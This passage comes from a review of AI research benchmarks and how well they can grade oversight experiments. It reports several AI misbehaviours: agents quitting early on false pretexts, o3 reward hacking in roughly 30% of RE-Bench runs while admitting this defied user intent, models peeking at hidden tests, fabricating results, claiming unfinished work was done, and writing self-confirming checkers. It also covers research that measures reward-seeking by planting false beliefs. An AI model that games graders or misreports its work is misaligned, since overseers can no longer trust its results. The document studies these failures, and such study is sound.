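| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 21.0 | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IterativeAgent | 16.1 | 27.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| o1, BasicAgent | 13.2 | 19.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 24.4 | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Machine-learning PhDs, three papers only | 41.4 | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

The agents earned nearly all their credit for code that the judge marked as correct. They seldom got the code to run as the paper required, and they matched almost none of the results. The worked example above, which scored 37.5% without matching any result, is therefore fairly typical of good scores in 2025.

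The change of scaffold reversed the order of the two models. Under BasicAgent, every model except Claude often stopped early. Some models' output stated that the work was finished or had hit an unsolvable problem, and most models' output justified stopping with the false claim that the instructions asked for only a partial replication. The new scaffold forced models to continue, which nearly doubled o1's score, but Claude's score fell. The researchers suspect that the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's reasoning models. Nadgir and colleagues found an even larger effect on their corrected version of CORE-Bench. With the benchmark's original scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored only 51%, but GPT-5.4 scored 95% with Codex as the scaffold. These scores measure the model and scaffold together, so a low score may be weak evidence about the model itself.

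Changing the agent's scaffold and giving it reference code can raise scores on the code-only version considerably, even with the same model. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a library of techniques and tested code extracted from papers related to the one the agent has to replicate. On five papers, o3-mini scored 17.9% with BasicAgent, 42.3% with a scaffold designed for turning papers into code, and 53.2% when that scaffold could also use the library. With BasicAgent, the library added 24 points on one paper and nothing on another.

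Eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning provided the human scores. Three of them attempted each paper independently, working part-time. After a week the researchers graded the attempts and let only the best one continue. On the three papers with a full 48 hours of work, these best attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 scored 26.6%. The comparison favours the people somewhat, since theirs is a best-of-three score and the agents' scores are averages. The people could also use ChatGPT and other AI assistants. Even so, they earned only 8.9% of the credit for matching results. PaperBench is hard for people as well as agents, and 48 hours may be too little time to replicate one of these papers.

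The highest achievable score is also unclear. The papers' original code would not get full marks, because it is often incomplete or buggy, and Starace and colleagues do not report a complete replication of any of the papers. An agent that scores 40% may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

### Scores in 2026 and PaperBenchX

Scores on the full benchmark have risen more slowly than those on MLE-bench. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* reports 29.5% for Codex with GPT-5.5. The paper's best result is 33.7%, from the open-weight model GLM-5 in a scaffold that keeps plans, experiment records and diagnoses in shared files so that specialised sub-agents can continue each other's work. GLM-5 scored 22.6% with BasicAgent. Scores still vary widely between the papers being replicated, and Codex's ranged from 1.5% to 57%.

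These figures are not strictly comparable with those of 2025. The agents had 24 hours instead of 12 and used a different graphics processor, and GPT-5.4 replaced o3-mini as the judge and may be stricter or more lenient. Marking all 20 papers once cost about $832, which discourages repeated runs. Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are better treated as a lower limit on what agents could do in late 2026.

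In October, the company UniPat AI published a newer benchmark, *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026). It extends the approach beyond machine learning to 93 papers from fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry, materials science and robotics. The agent has to operate the simulation software that researchers in each field use. A simulation can finish normally and give plausible numbers for the wrong physical system, so running without errors does not show that the result is correct.

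Each task covers one key claim instead of a whole paper. An expert runs the experiment, writes the rubric, and then reruns the reference solution from a clean start to confirm that a complete solution is possible within the time limit. The expert also scores successful, partly successful and invalid solutions to check that the rubric distinguishes them, and two other experts review the task. As in PaperBench, the evaluators delete the agent's earlier outputs, rerun its code and grade only what the rerun produces.

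The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, averaged 59.1%. Wu and colleagues count a task as fully reproduced if the agent scores above 90% on it, and GPT-6 Astra did this for 13 of the 93 tasks. There were 71 tasks that none of the ten agents they tested fully reproduced. The rubrics sort the requirements into modelling, execution and validation, where validation covers the analysis of the outputs and whether they support the claim. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% on modelling, 69% on execution and 53% on validation.

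This is a large advance over the agents of 2025, which wrote code but rarely got it to produce anything. The difficulty has moved to a later stage, validation. One task was to simulate a component that couples light into a photonic chip. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for execution but only 42% for validation, and in one configuration its simulated coupling was far too weak. Of the 304 attempts in the study that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 passed the 90% threshold overall.

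An overseer can't conclude that an experiment confirmed a claim just because it ran to completion and its model was set up sensibly. Wu and colleagues' data include many attempts that met both conditions but didn't confirm the claim, along with marks that show where they failed. Where a simple check won't do, the marks depend on the opinion of GPT-5.6-sol, which grades all ten agents, including itself.

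### Where the judgment went

Before an agent starts on a PaperBench task, other people have made most of the decisions that research requires. The original researchers chose the question, devised the method, picked the experiments to test it and decided when they had enough evidence. Conference reviewers judged the result worth attention. Starace and colleagues then removed papers that were purely theoretical, needed several machines or new data from human participants, or gave too little detail to replicate.

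Two research engineers drafted each paper's rubric, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and one of the paper's authors checked it and resolved ambiguities. This took several weeks per paper. The team wrote to 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. They found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality, and the models they tried, including o1, could summarise a paper well but could not write a reliable rubric for it.

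Much of this effort went into deciding what matters in a paper and how much. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be just as valid, and the choice of rubric can change a score considerably. If the rubric in the earlier example had given the two contributions equal weight, the ranking of the two attempts would have reversed, with the first agent's scoring 25% instead of 37.5% and the second agent's 50% instead of 25%.

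Detailed rubrics also leave less for the judge to decide, because the people who write them make some of the judgments in advance. Starace and colleagues tried merging the lower branches of a rubric so that the judge assessed larger pieces of work at once. On one submission this cut the cost of grading to a tenth and left the score nearly the same, but in other cases the results were unsatisfactory. They expect coarser rubrics to be enough for more reliable judges.

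PaperBench does leave the agent one decision of this kind. The agent doesn't have time to replicate everything, so its instructions tell it to use its own judgment about which parts of the paper are most important. The rubric's weights reward it for agreeing with the authors. In 2025 all the agents did this badly and failed to plan how to use their limited time. But the score combines the choice of what to work on with the quality of the work, so a low score could come from bad choices or bad code.

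The newer benchmarks leave fewer decisions to the agent. For PaperBenchX, experts specify the claim, the conditions and the evidence required, which takes about ten hours per task, including checks. Salunkhe and colleagues used a language model to select each paper's central claim and the reported experiment that supports it and needs the least computing. People then audited the papers, mainly to confirm that the code and data were available and the computing estimates were realistic. This method makes it practical to build a new set of tasks every year, but each task now tests only one number.

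In all these benchmarks, the agent is also given the result it should find, so if its own result differs, it has good reason to suspect its code. A researcher who gets an unexpected result in new work must also consider that the idea is wrong or that the result is a discovery. Agents don't always use this advantage. The most common mistake Salunkhe and colleagues found, in 63 of 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An agent that skips this check is unlikely to devise a good substitute in new research, where there are no published numbers to check against.

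For an oversight experiment, a rubric provides more detail than a medal or an error figure. Experimenters can give an overseer the paper and the submission, ask which results the agent has replicated, and compare the answers with experts' marks on each leaf of the rubric. An overall verdict is harder to assess. An overseer without the rubric has to decide which contributions matter, so a disagreement with the official score may be a mistake or a different but equally reasonable weighting. Giving the overseer the rubric removes this ambiguity, but it also removes a decision that overseers of open-ended research would have to make themselves.

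## Whether a high score means good work

An overseer who rejects high-scoring work may be right. PaperBench's judge misgrades about one requirement in six, and high scores can also mislead for more systematic reasons. The model may have memorised a solution during training, or the agent may have used forbidden help. The agent may also have used *reward hacking*, which means raising its score by means that defeat the score's purpose. Or the grader may work as intended but not check something a user would care about. All of this happens on tasks with a settled question and a fixed metric, so it would affect oversight experiments even if real research had both.

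### Memorised solutions

*Contamination* occurs when material a model saw in training inflates its benchmark score. MLE-bench is vulnerable to it. Competition winners often explain their methods in public, and the answers for most of the test sets are public too, because Chan and colleagues built those sets from public training data. In an early experiment, they gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of a Kaggle dataset about the Titanic, and it reproduced several more rows.

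To find out whether this mattered for their results, they measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data. For a document of n tokens, familiarity is the average of these probabilities:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

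MLE-bench averaged GPT-4o's familiarity score over each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which winners typically write. GPT-4o did no better on the competitions it was more familiar with.

They also rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name and any mention of Kaggle. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the disguised descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The standard errors are 1.0 and 0.6 points, so these figures are still compatible with a real difference of two points, about a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. A model might also recognise the datasets, which were not changed.

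These tests suggest that a large effect is unlikely for one model from 2024, but Chan and colleagues don't claim that this holds for later models. Starace and colleagues thought PaperBench was fairly safe in 2025 because its papers were so recent, although the original code for almost all of them was online. That reason no longer holds for models trained in 2026. The remedy is to build new tasks, and the cheaper methods have an advantage here because they can produce a fresh set every year.

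Contamination distorts a capability score more than it distorts an oversight experiment. If an agent submits a memorised solution that works, an overseer who approves it has judged the work correctly. The experiment is at greater risk when the overseer is a language model that was trained on the solutions, because it could recognise good work without checking it and would lose that advantage on new research.

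### Forbidden help

For each PaperBench paper, Starace and colleagues keep a list of banned websites, including the authors' code and any known replications. A program searches the agent's logs for these addresses, and a person reviews each match along with the surrounding lines. Of the 646 runs, 10 (1.5%) were disqualified this way. The true share of violations may be higher, since the search covers only listed sites.

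Chan and colleagues checked the medal-winning submissions in two ways. They used a small language model to search the logs and code for signs that the agent had written predictions by hand, called another language model for help or tried to reach unauthorised material. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's winning submissions for handwritten predictions, but when people reviewed the flags for all the agents, every one was a false alarm. They also used a plagiarism detector to compare the submitted code with the top 50 public notebooks for the same competition. It found no file that was more than 60% similar to a notebook, the threshold for a flag.

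False alarms take up reviewers' time, but they are harmless if someone reads them all. They also don't show how many violations the checker missed. The plagiarism detector can rule out wholesale copying of those notebooks, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's reuse of someone's general strategy is hard to detect. The leaked test answers behind the top score on MLE-bench's leaderboard became known only because the developers reported them.

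### Reward hacking

NIST, the US standards agency, says an evaluation's tasks and scoring should capture what the evaluator intends and resist gaming by the models. Gaming is harder to prevent with agents because they can run code and often use the internet, which gives them many unintended ways to complete a task.

OpenAI's model o3 reward-hacked about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, including every run on one task, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). That was more than 43 times its rate on HCAST, a larger collection of mostly software tasks, where it hacked 0.7% of runs. METR suggests the rate was higher because o3 could see RE-Bench's whole scoring function, which made bypassing it both easier and more likely to occur to the model. But RE-Bench's tasks are also harder and use a different scaffold, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

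Misunderstanding doesn't explain most of the cheating. After o3 planned a hack for one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, adding an instruction to solve the problem as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. Human experts had a financial incentive to score well on the same tasks, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar. The experts had simpler ways to cheat, though, such as starting the clock late.

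Warning a model about the consequences of cheating may work better than asking it not to cheat. In a small rerun published by the training organisation BlueDot, o3 hacked the task in all ten runs, and clearer instructions didn't help. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification cut this to three out of ten. The rerun covered only one task and very few runs, but the result is plausible because a model can learn what the grader will reward from a warning about consequences, but not from an appeal to the user's wishes.

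METR found the RE-Bench cases by inspecting runs with suspiciously high scores, then reading every run on the task families where hacking had turned up. Many hacking attempts had failed, so METR would have missed them by looking only at high scores. On HCAST, where scores can't exceed 1, METR used a second model to screen the runs instead. It compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two cases, the model found two more, and the search for high scores found one more.

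Ecologists use overlaps of this kind to estimate animal populations. If the two methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is the product of their counts divided by the overlap, or 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, only one more than the five found. But the methods probably don't miss cases independently, because both would miss a subtle hack with an unremarkable score. METR says its figures may be considerably too low.

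By 2026 the problem had grown enough to make a headline measurement almost meaningless. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

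| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The usual method underrates the model if it could have solved some of the tasks honestly, while leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. OpenAI also reports cases of "fabricating research results" in its documentation for the GPT-5.6 models, as quoted by the trade site R&D World. Fabrication may be the more serious fault in open-ended research, where there may be no test that would catch it.

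Undetected reward hacking makes an oversight experiment penalise the skill it is supposed to measure. Suppose 100 attempts have high scores and 30 of them are hacked. A careful overseer rejects those 30 and approves the rest, while a careless one approves all 100. If the experimenters use the score as ground truth, the careless overseer is marked right 100% of the time and the careful one 70%. Someone therefore has to read the high-scoring attempts before the score can serve as ground truth, and METR warns that this reading is getting harder. Even when a program checks the result, telling a clever optimisation from a hack can take specialist knowledge.

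### Tests passed and work accepted

An agent can also follow every rule and pass a flawless grader, yet still produce something nobody wants. In March, METR (2026) measured this gap for *SWE-bench Verified*, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The agent writes a patch to resolve an issue, and a program tests it. In a real project, a maintainer would decide whether to accept it.

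Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, covering 95 issues and five models, from an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know who or what had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches, so maintainers' decisions are noisy. To allow for this, METR divides every model's approval rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%.

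After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some of these broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The gap was similar when METR counted every patch that a maintainer considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so fussiness about the last details doesn't fully explain it.

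The adjustment may be too kind to the agents. It allows for maintainers who reject good patches, but not for those who accept bad ones. If maintainers approve 68% of good patches and a fraction f of bad ones, and r is the raw approval rate, the share of patches that are good is

$$q = \frac{r - f}{0.68 - f}$$

With r at 34%, q is 50% if maintainers never accept a bad patch, but 41% if they accept 10% of bad patches. But reviewers may have approved some of the human patches because they recognised them, which would make the agents' adjusted figures too low.

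METR does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a maintainer's comments. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the figures don't describe the agents of late 2026. Weak evidence suggests that maintainers' approval rates were rising about ten points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappears among models that were the best of their time.

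Tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI's review of coding benchmarks found that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because they were written to check one specific change and not every valid solution. This was rare in the METR study, where maintainers checked 27 issues and in only one of them accepted a patch that had failed the tests.

Research benchmarks probably have a similar gap, though its size is unknown. MLE-bench grades only a file of predictions, not the code that produced it. An agent could therefore win a gold medal with a program that nobody can understand or adapt, and a user who wanted to build on the work would reasonably reject it. PaperBench's rubrics cover more, but still only what their writers thought to include. An overseer who rejects high-scoring work for such reasons is judging it by a different standard from the benchmark's. Experimenters have to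 decide in advance whether they want overseers to judge work by the benchmark's criteria or by its usefulness to someone building on it.

### What training on graded tasks may teach

Developers also train models on tasks with automatic scores. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. Developers hope the model learns to do what they want, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, a tendency known as *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell the two apart from the results.

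Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving models false beliefs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one coding habit and another authority, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The habits are matters of taste, such as using single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on a version with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

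If the first copy favours the habit more than the second does, the model sides with the grader. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} R_1 - \operatorname{logit} R_2, \qquad \operatorname{logit} R = \ln\frac{R}{1-R}$$

Here $R_1$ is how often the habit appears when the grader supposedly prefers it, and $R_2$ is how often it appears when the other authority supposedly does. The authorities' preferences have to conflict because, in earlier trials, the researchers changed the models' beliefs about only one authority, and the models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. The researchers tested the final method on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority each time.

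They then applied it to successive versions of o3 saved during a capabilities training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided more with the grader, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

One experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The gap between the two rates, in log-odds, grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one. Both sets of documents made the early version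 more honest than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the gap between a version's two rates is more informative than either rate alone.

The o3 experiments used unreleased versions of a model from 2025, covered only coding environments, and found a stronger upward trend on some tasks than on others. They do show that training on scored tasks can strengthen reward-seeking without anyone intending it. Højmark and colleagues doubt that a wider range of tasks would be enough to prevent this, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader wants scores well on all of them. They also expect further training to strengthen the tendency, since attention to the grader is a general strategy that works in many environments. More variety might even favour this strategy over tricks that work on only one kind of task, because attention to the grader can raise a model's score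 on every task. The o3 experiments followed a single training run, so they don't test whether variety has this effect.

A large and varied collection of graded research tasks could be useful for measuring agents but risky to train them on. An agent trained on these tasks might work carefully when a program checks the result but aim only to persuade when a person does, because in open-ended research the overseer takes the grader's place. METR expects something like reward hacking wherever training rewards a response for convincing a judge. It also points out that such behavior could hold back alignment research more than capabilities research, which has more reliable metrics.

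### Repairing and hiding the grader

One reply is that most of this is bad engineering. Benchmark builders can hide a grader from the agent and repair it when an agent exploits it. METR recommends using detected hacks to fix the scoring function instead of punishing the model, since punishment may teach a model to hack in ways that the detector misses. OpenAI also reports that flaws in evaluations have recently become easier to detect, and the CORE-Bench team found dozens of errors and shortcuts by searching agents' logs. PaperBench already hides its rubric and reruns every submission on a fresh machine, although Starace and colleagues say that they can't yet rule out loopholes.

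Hiding the grader removes at most one of the four causes, reward hacking. It doesn't stop the model from using solutions it learned in training; preventing that requires new tasks. Forbidden help usually comes from somewhere other than the grader, so preventing it requires restricting access and having someone check the logs.

Hiding the grader is only a partial defence, even against reward hacking. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol obtain information about tests it was not supposed to see. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming tasks, found that extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while a language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear cases. Unclear cases still need review by someone who understands the task.

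Hiding the grader also doesn't stop a model from seeking reward, because the model can guess what the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in its written reasoning about what a hypothetical grader would probably check. Anthropic also monitored the model's internal activity and, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, found signs that the model was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned one. Guessing well leads to good work if the grader is good, but reward-seeking becomes a problem when the grader is flawed or absent.

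Missing criteria are easier to fix in principle, since benchmark builders can add whatever users complain about. METR's maintainers could usually explain what was wrong with a patch once they saw it, and a project could turn many of those objections into tests. That works for the kind of patch that projects receive every week, but reviewers of new research may have objections that nobody has had reason to raise before.

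## Research judgment and whether it can be scored

People doing new research make choices that are not determined by a score, so their work attracts objections that nobody listed in advance. In *open-ended research*, they must also decide what question to ask, what evidence would answer it and when to stop. *Research judgment*, called research taste in many papers, is the ability to make these choices well without a score as a guide.

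### The decisions in a research project

One paper in PaperBench, about predicting what a language model forgets when developers correct a mistake, required a series of decisions, perhaps like these (the details are invented). The researchers chose to ask how to predict forgetting rather than how to prevent it. They hypothesised, perhaps, that a model forgets examples similar to the one being corrected. They decided what evidence would settle the matter, including which models and datasets to use and which simpler method to beat. When an early experiment gave a surprisingly good number, they had to decide whether to trust it or look for a bug. They abandoned an approach that might have worked with another month's effort. They stopped when they decided they had enough evidence to convince a sceptical reader.

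The three benchmarks leave only some of these decisions to the agent:

| Decision | RE-Bench | MLE-bench | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which question | Settled by the task | Settled by the competition | Settled by the paper |
| Which hypotheses | Left to the agent, but only about what will raise the score | Left to the agent, but only about what will raise the score | Settled by the paper |
| What evidence would settle it | Settled by the scoring function | Settled by the official metric, though the agent designs its own validation | Mostly settled by the paper and the hidden rubric |
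| Which result to trust | Mostly settled, since the agent can usually check its score | Left to the agent until the final grading | Partly settled, since the agent knows what the paper found |
| When to abandon a line | Left to the agent | Left to the agent | The agent may skip parts but not replace the method |
| When to stop | Left to the agent, within the time limit | Left to the agent, within the time limit | Left to the agent, within the time limit |

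Other benchmark builders classify these benchmarks slightly differently. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) classifies RE-Bench and MLE-bench, but not PaperBench, as testing whether agents can generate hypotheses. Garikaparthi and colleagues rate RE-Bench and MLE-bench as only partly open-ended. Both views are defensible, because an agent on these two benchmarks can come up with as many ideas as it likes, but every idea must be aimed at raising a given score.

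### Cases that test the distinction

A fixed metric can leave a lot of room for judgment. On RE-Bench's kernel task, the agent may use any algorithm, and picking a promising one is a research decision. But the agent can also measure the speed of each attempt, so it can make up for poor judgment by trying many things. The scaling-law task is harder to classify. The agent has to choose which small training runs to use as evidence about larger ones, and a good researcher should choose better than a bad one, but METR had already decided what the agent should predict and how to score the prediction.

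Some papers are too vague to replicate without guessing. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that papers often leave out intermediate steps and scatter important details across appendices and code. Suppose a paper doesn't say how the researchers cleaned their data, and the main result appears under one plausible method but not under another. A careful researcher would try both and report that the finding depends on the choice. A replication benchmark instead grades the agent against what the original researchers did. PaperBench reduces the guesswork by supplying addenda and leaving out papers with too little detail. Where guesswork remains, the agent loses marks for choosing differently from the original researchers, even if its choice was just as reasonable.

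A replication can also fail because the paper is wrong. PaperBench's result requirements are met only if the outcome agrees with the paper, so an agent that does everything correctly and finds that the claim is false gets zero on them, just as an agent with a bug would. Benchmark builders try to keep such cases out. Kon and colleagues run the original code for their tasks where they have it, and if the output doesn't match the paper, they send the task back for revision. The answer key wouldn't be reliable without this check, but the check removes the cases where it is hardest to decide which result to trust. In an oversight experiment scored against the paper, an overseer who approved a correct refutation would be marked wrong.

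### Giving decisions back to the agent

Since 2025, several groups have tried to give some of these decisions back to the agent while still scoring its work. Kon and colleagues supply the research question and let the agent design the experiment. In ResearchGym, a paper's new method is withheld, and the agent must invent one that beats the older methods. AIRS-Bench is similar but provides no starting code. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) requires a complete follow-up paper in a direction that nobody has published on. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in the middle of somebody else's project.

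| Benchmark | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-Bench, 2025 | o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Amazon Nova Pro, DeepSeek R1 | The best agent got 0.5% of experiments fully right and running |
| ResearchGym, 2026 | GPT-5, with further runs of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5 beat the older methods in 1 of 15 runs |
| AIRS-Bench, February 2026 | GPT-4o, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, CWM, Devstral | Agents exceeded the best human result on 4 tasks and missed it on 16 |
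| Into the Unknown, October 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5; GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra; DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | None of 135 papers met every condition |
| ARE-bench, November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max, Qwen3.8-27B | The best model passed every check on 66.2% of tasks |

The figures from EXP-Bench, ResearchGym and AIRS-Bench describe models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do. They are more useful for showing what each kind of score can measure.

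EXP-Bench has 461 tasks from 51 papers. The agent gets an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed, and it must work out which variables to change and which to hold constant. A language model compares the agent's design, code and conclusion with the paper's. o3-mini met 18.4% of the design criteria on average and got all three parts right in 1.4% of tasks. The answer key for the design is the experiment the original researchers ran, so an agent that devises a different but equally informative experiment may lose marks.

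ResearchGym avoids this problem by scoring results, but a poor result could come from a bad idea or a bad implementation. To separate the two, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the central idea of the withheld method and ran it again. It still didn't beat the older methods. On one task it described the idea correctly, but the component that was supposed to generate training data never produced any. For GPT-5, at least, execution seems to have been the bigger obstacle. The agents' ideas also varied little. In more than 20 runs on one task, about teaching a model new things without losing old ones, every agent combined small trainable add-ons with a penalty for changing important weights, though the agents gave these near-identical methods different names. Yet in its one successful run, on a different task, GPT-5 beat both the older methods and the withheld human solution.

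Lupidi and colleagues give the agent a problem, a dataset and a metric, so it makes roughly the same decisions as in MLE-bench. The bar is higher because the agent must beat the best published result rather than earn a medal. They tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold at least ten times each on every task, for at least 140 attempts per task, and only about 1.6% of the results beat the human best. The four successes therefore depend, as pass@k does, on a grader that can identify the rare good attempt.

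### When nobody has the answer

*Into the Unknown* goes further than these benchmarks because its tasks have no reference answer. Ten scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions a successful one would have to meet. About half of the 15 follow-ups have no metric to optimise. One asks how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless, and the agent has to decide which experiment would answer that. The scientists set their conditions beforehand, unlike in a shadow evaluation, where researchers with an unpublished paper grade an agent's attempt at the same question afterwards.

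Although the agents had no time limit and knew all the conditions, 114 of the 135 papers failed the integrity checks. In 90 cases the paper didn't match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed some piece of work. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the other agents, passing every check on 11 of its 15 papers.

The headline score of zero reflects a strict rule that fails a paper for missing a single item. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked a required file or record, such as a timestamped plan. Only 83 missed the scientific targets, so the other 52 failed for other reasons. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model tested, met 84% of the items specific to the scientists' directions. However, Lee and colleagues also used it as the judge, so it graded its own papers as well as the other models'.

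They also read 64 of the trajectories to see how the agents made decisions. In 58, the agent accepted its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a checker based on the same incomplete list, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete. In 34 trajectories, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but didn't go back to fix it, and in 21 it narrowed the task without permission.

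The decision to stop is especially hard to grade. After many attempts to improve its method, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it still missed the scientist's target and wrote the paper anyway, reporting the shortfall. Lee and colleagues count this as insufficient backtracking. A human supervisor might have called it an honest negative result and a sensible time to stop. Settling the question would require knowing what further work would have achieved. The benchmark provides only indirect evidence of this, because the comparison is between runs on different papers, where the same agent's longer runs were no better than its shorter ones.

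In ARE-bench, people make the large decisions and the agent has to respect them. Each of its 75 tasks comes from a recorded session between a researcher and an agent, and the task folder still contains outdated files and failed attempts from earlier work. One task was to repair a broken training program. Two agents got it running again, but one changed parts of the method that the project's reference paper required, and it passed only 16 of the 20 checks.

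Three of the models passed about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested work and general good practice. When the checks also covered earlier decisions and the existing files, the same deliveries passed only 28% to 40% of tasks. Lin and colleagues also report that Qwen3.8-Max completed fewer than 40% of the ARE-bench tasks, although it scores 93% on the code-only version of PaperBench, according to its developer. Experimental design was among the three hardest stages for every model. But even the design tasks test whether an agent can follow a researcher's intentions, and the checklists deliberately leave out matters of personal preference.

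### How TASTE scores judgment

None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can tell which project is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) addresses that question for AI safety research by showing a model two research proposals and asking which one an experienced safety researcher preferred.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate the proposals. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. The model inferred questions that might have prompted these, and the team added some questions of its own. For each of 45 questions, the model then wrote 80 new proposals, which a series of filters reduced to three. One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones, which improved their quality in the team's opinion but made them less novel.

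Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the resulting 135 proposals. Four of them read each set of three, scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

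Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than two people tossing coins. Among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, the figure was 68%. Discussion alone did not produce the improvement:

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
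| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement fell slightly overall. It rose only among strong-confidence preferences, by nine points, and chance could easily account for that difference with 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Discussion may still have helped in a way that pooling opinions did not, because averaging two partners' original scores gave 57%.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored both with strong confidence and at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, mostly of proposals written for different questions. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answers 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

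The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. This is not much evidence of judgment, because a model guessing at random has about a 4% chance of doing this well on 92 pairs, and among 19 independent guessers there is roughly an even chance that at least one would. Still, Fable 5 reached 60% at its maximum effort and only 48% when set to reason briefly, which suggests that its result wasn't all luck.

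Part of the models' difficulty was in following instructions, which had little to do with research. Like the human researchers, they were told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, but they often did. On the 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. On the other 74 pairs, where this tendency mattered less, it scored 69% with the questions visible.

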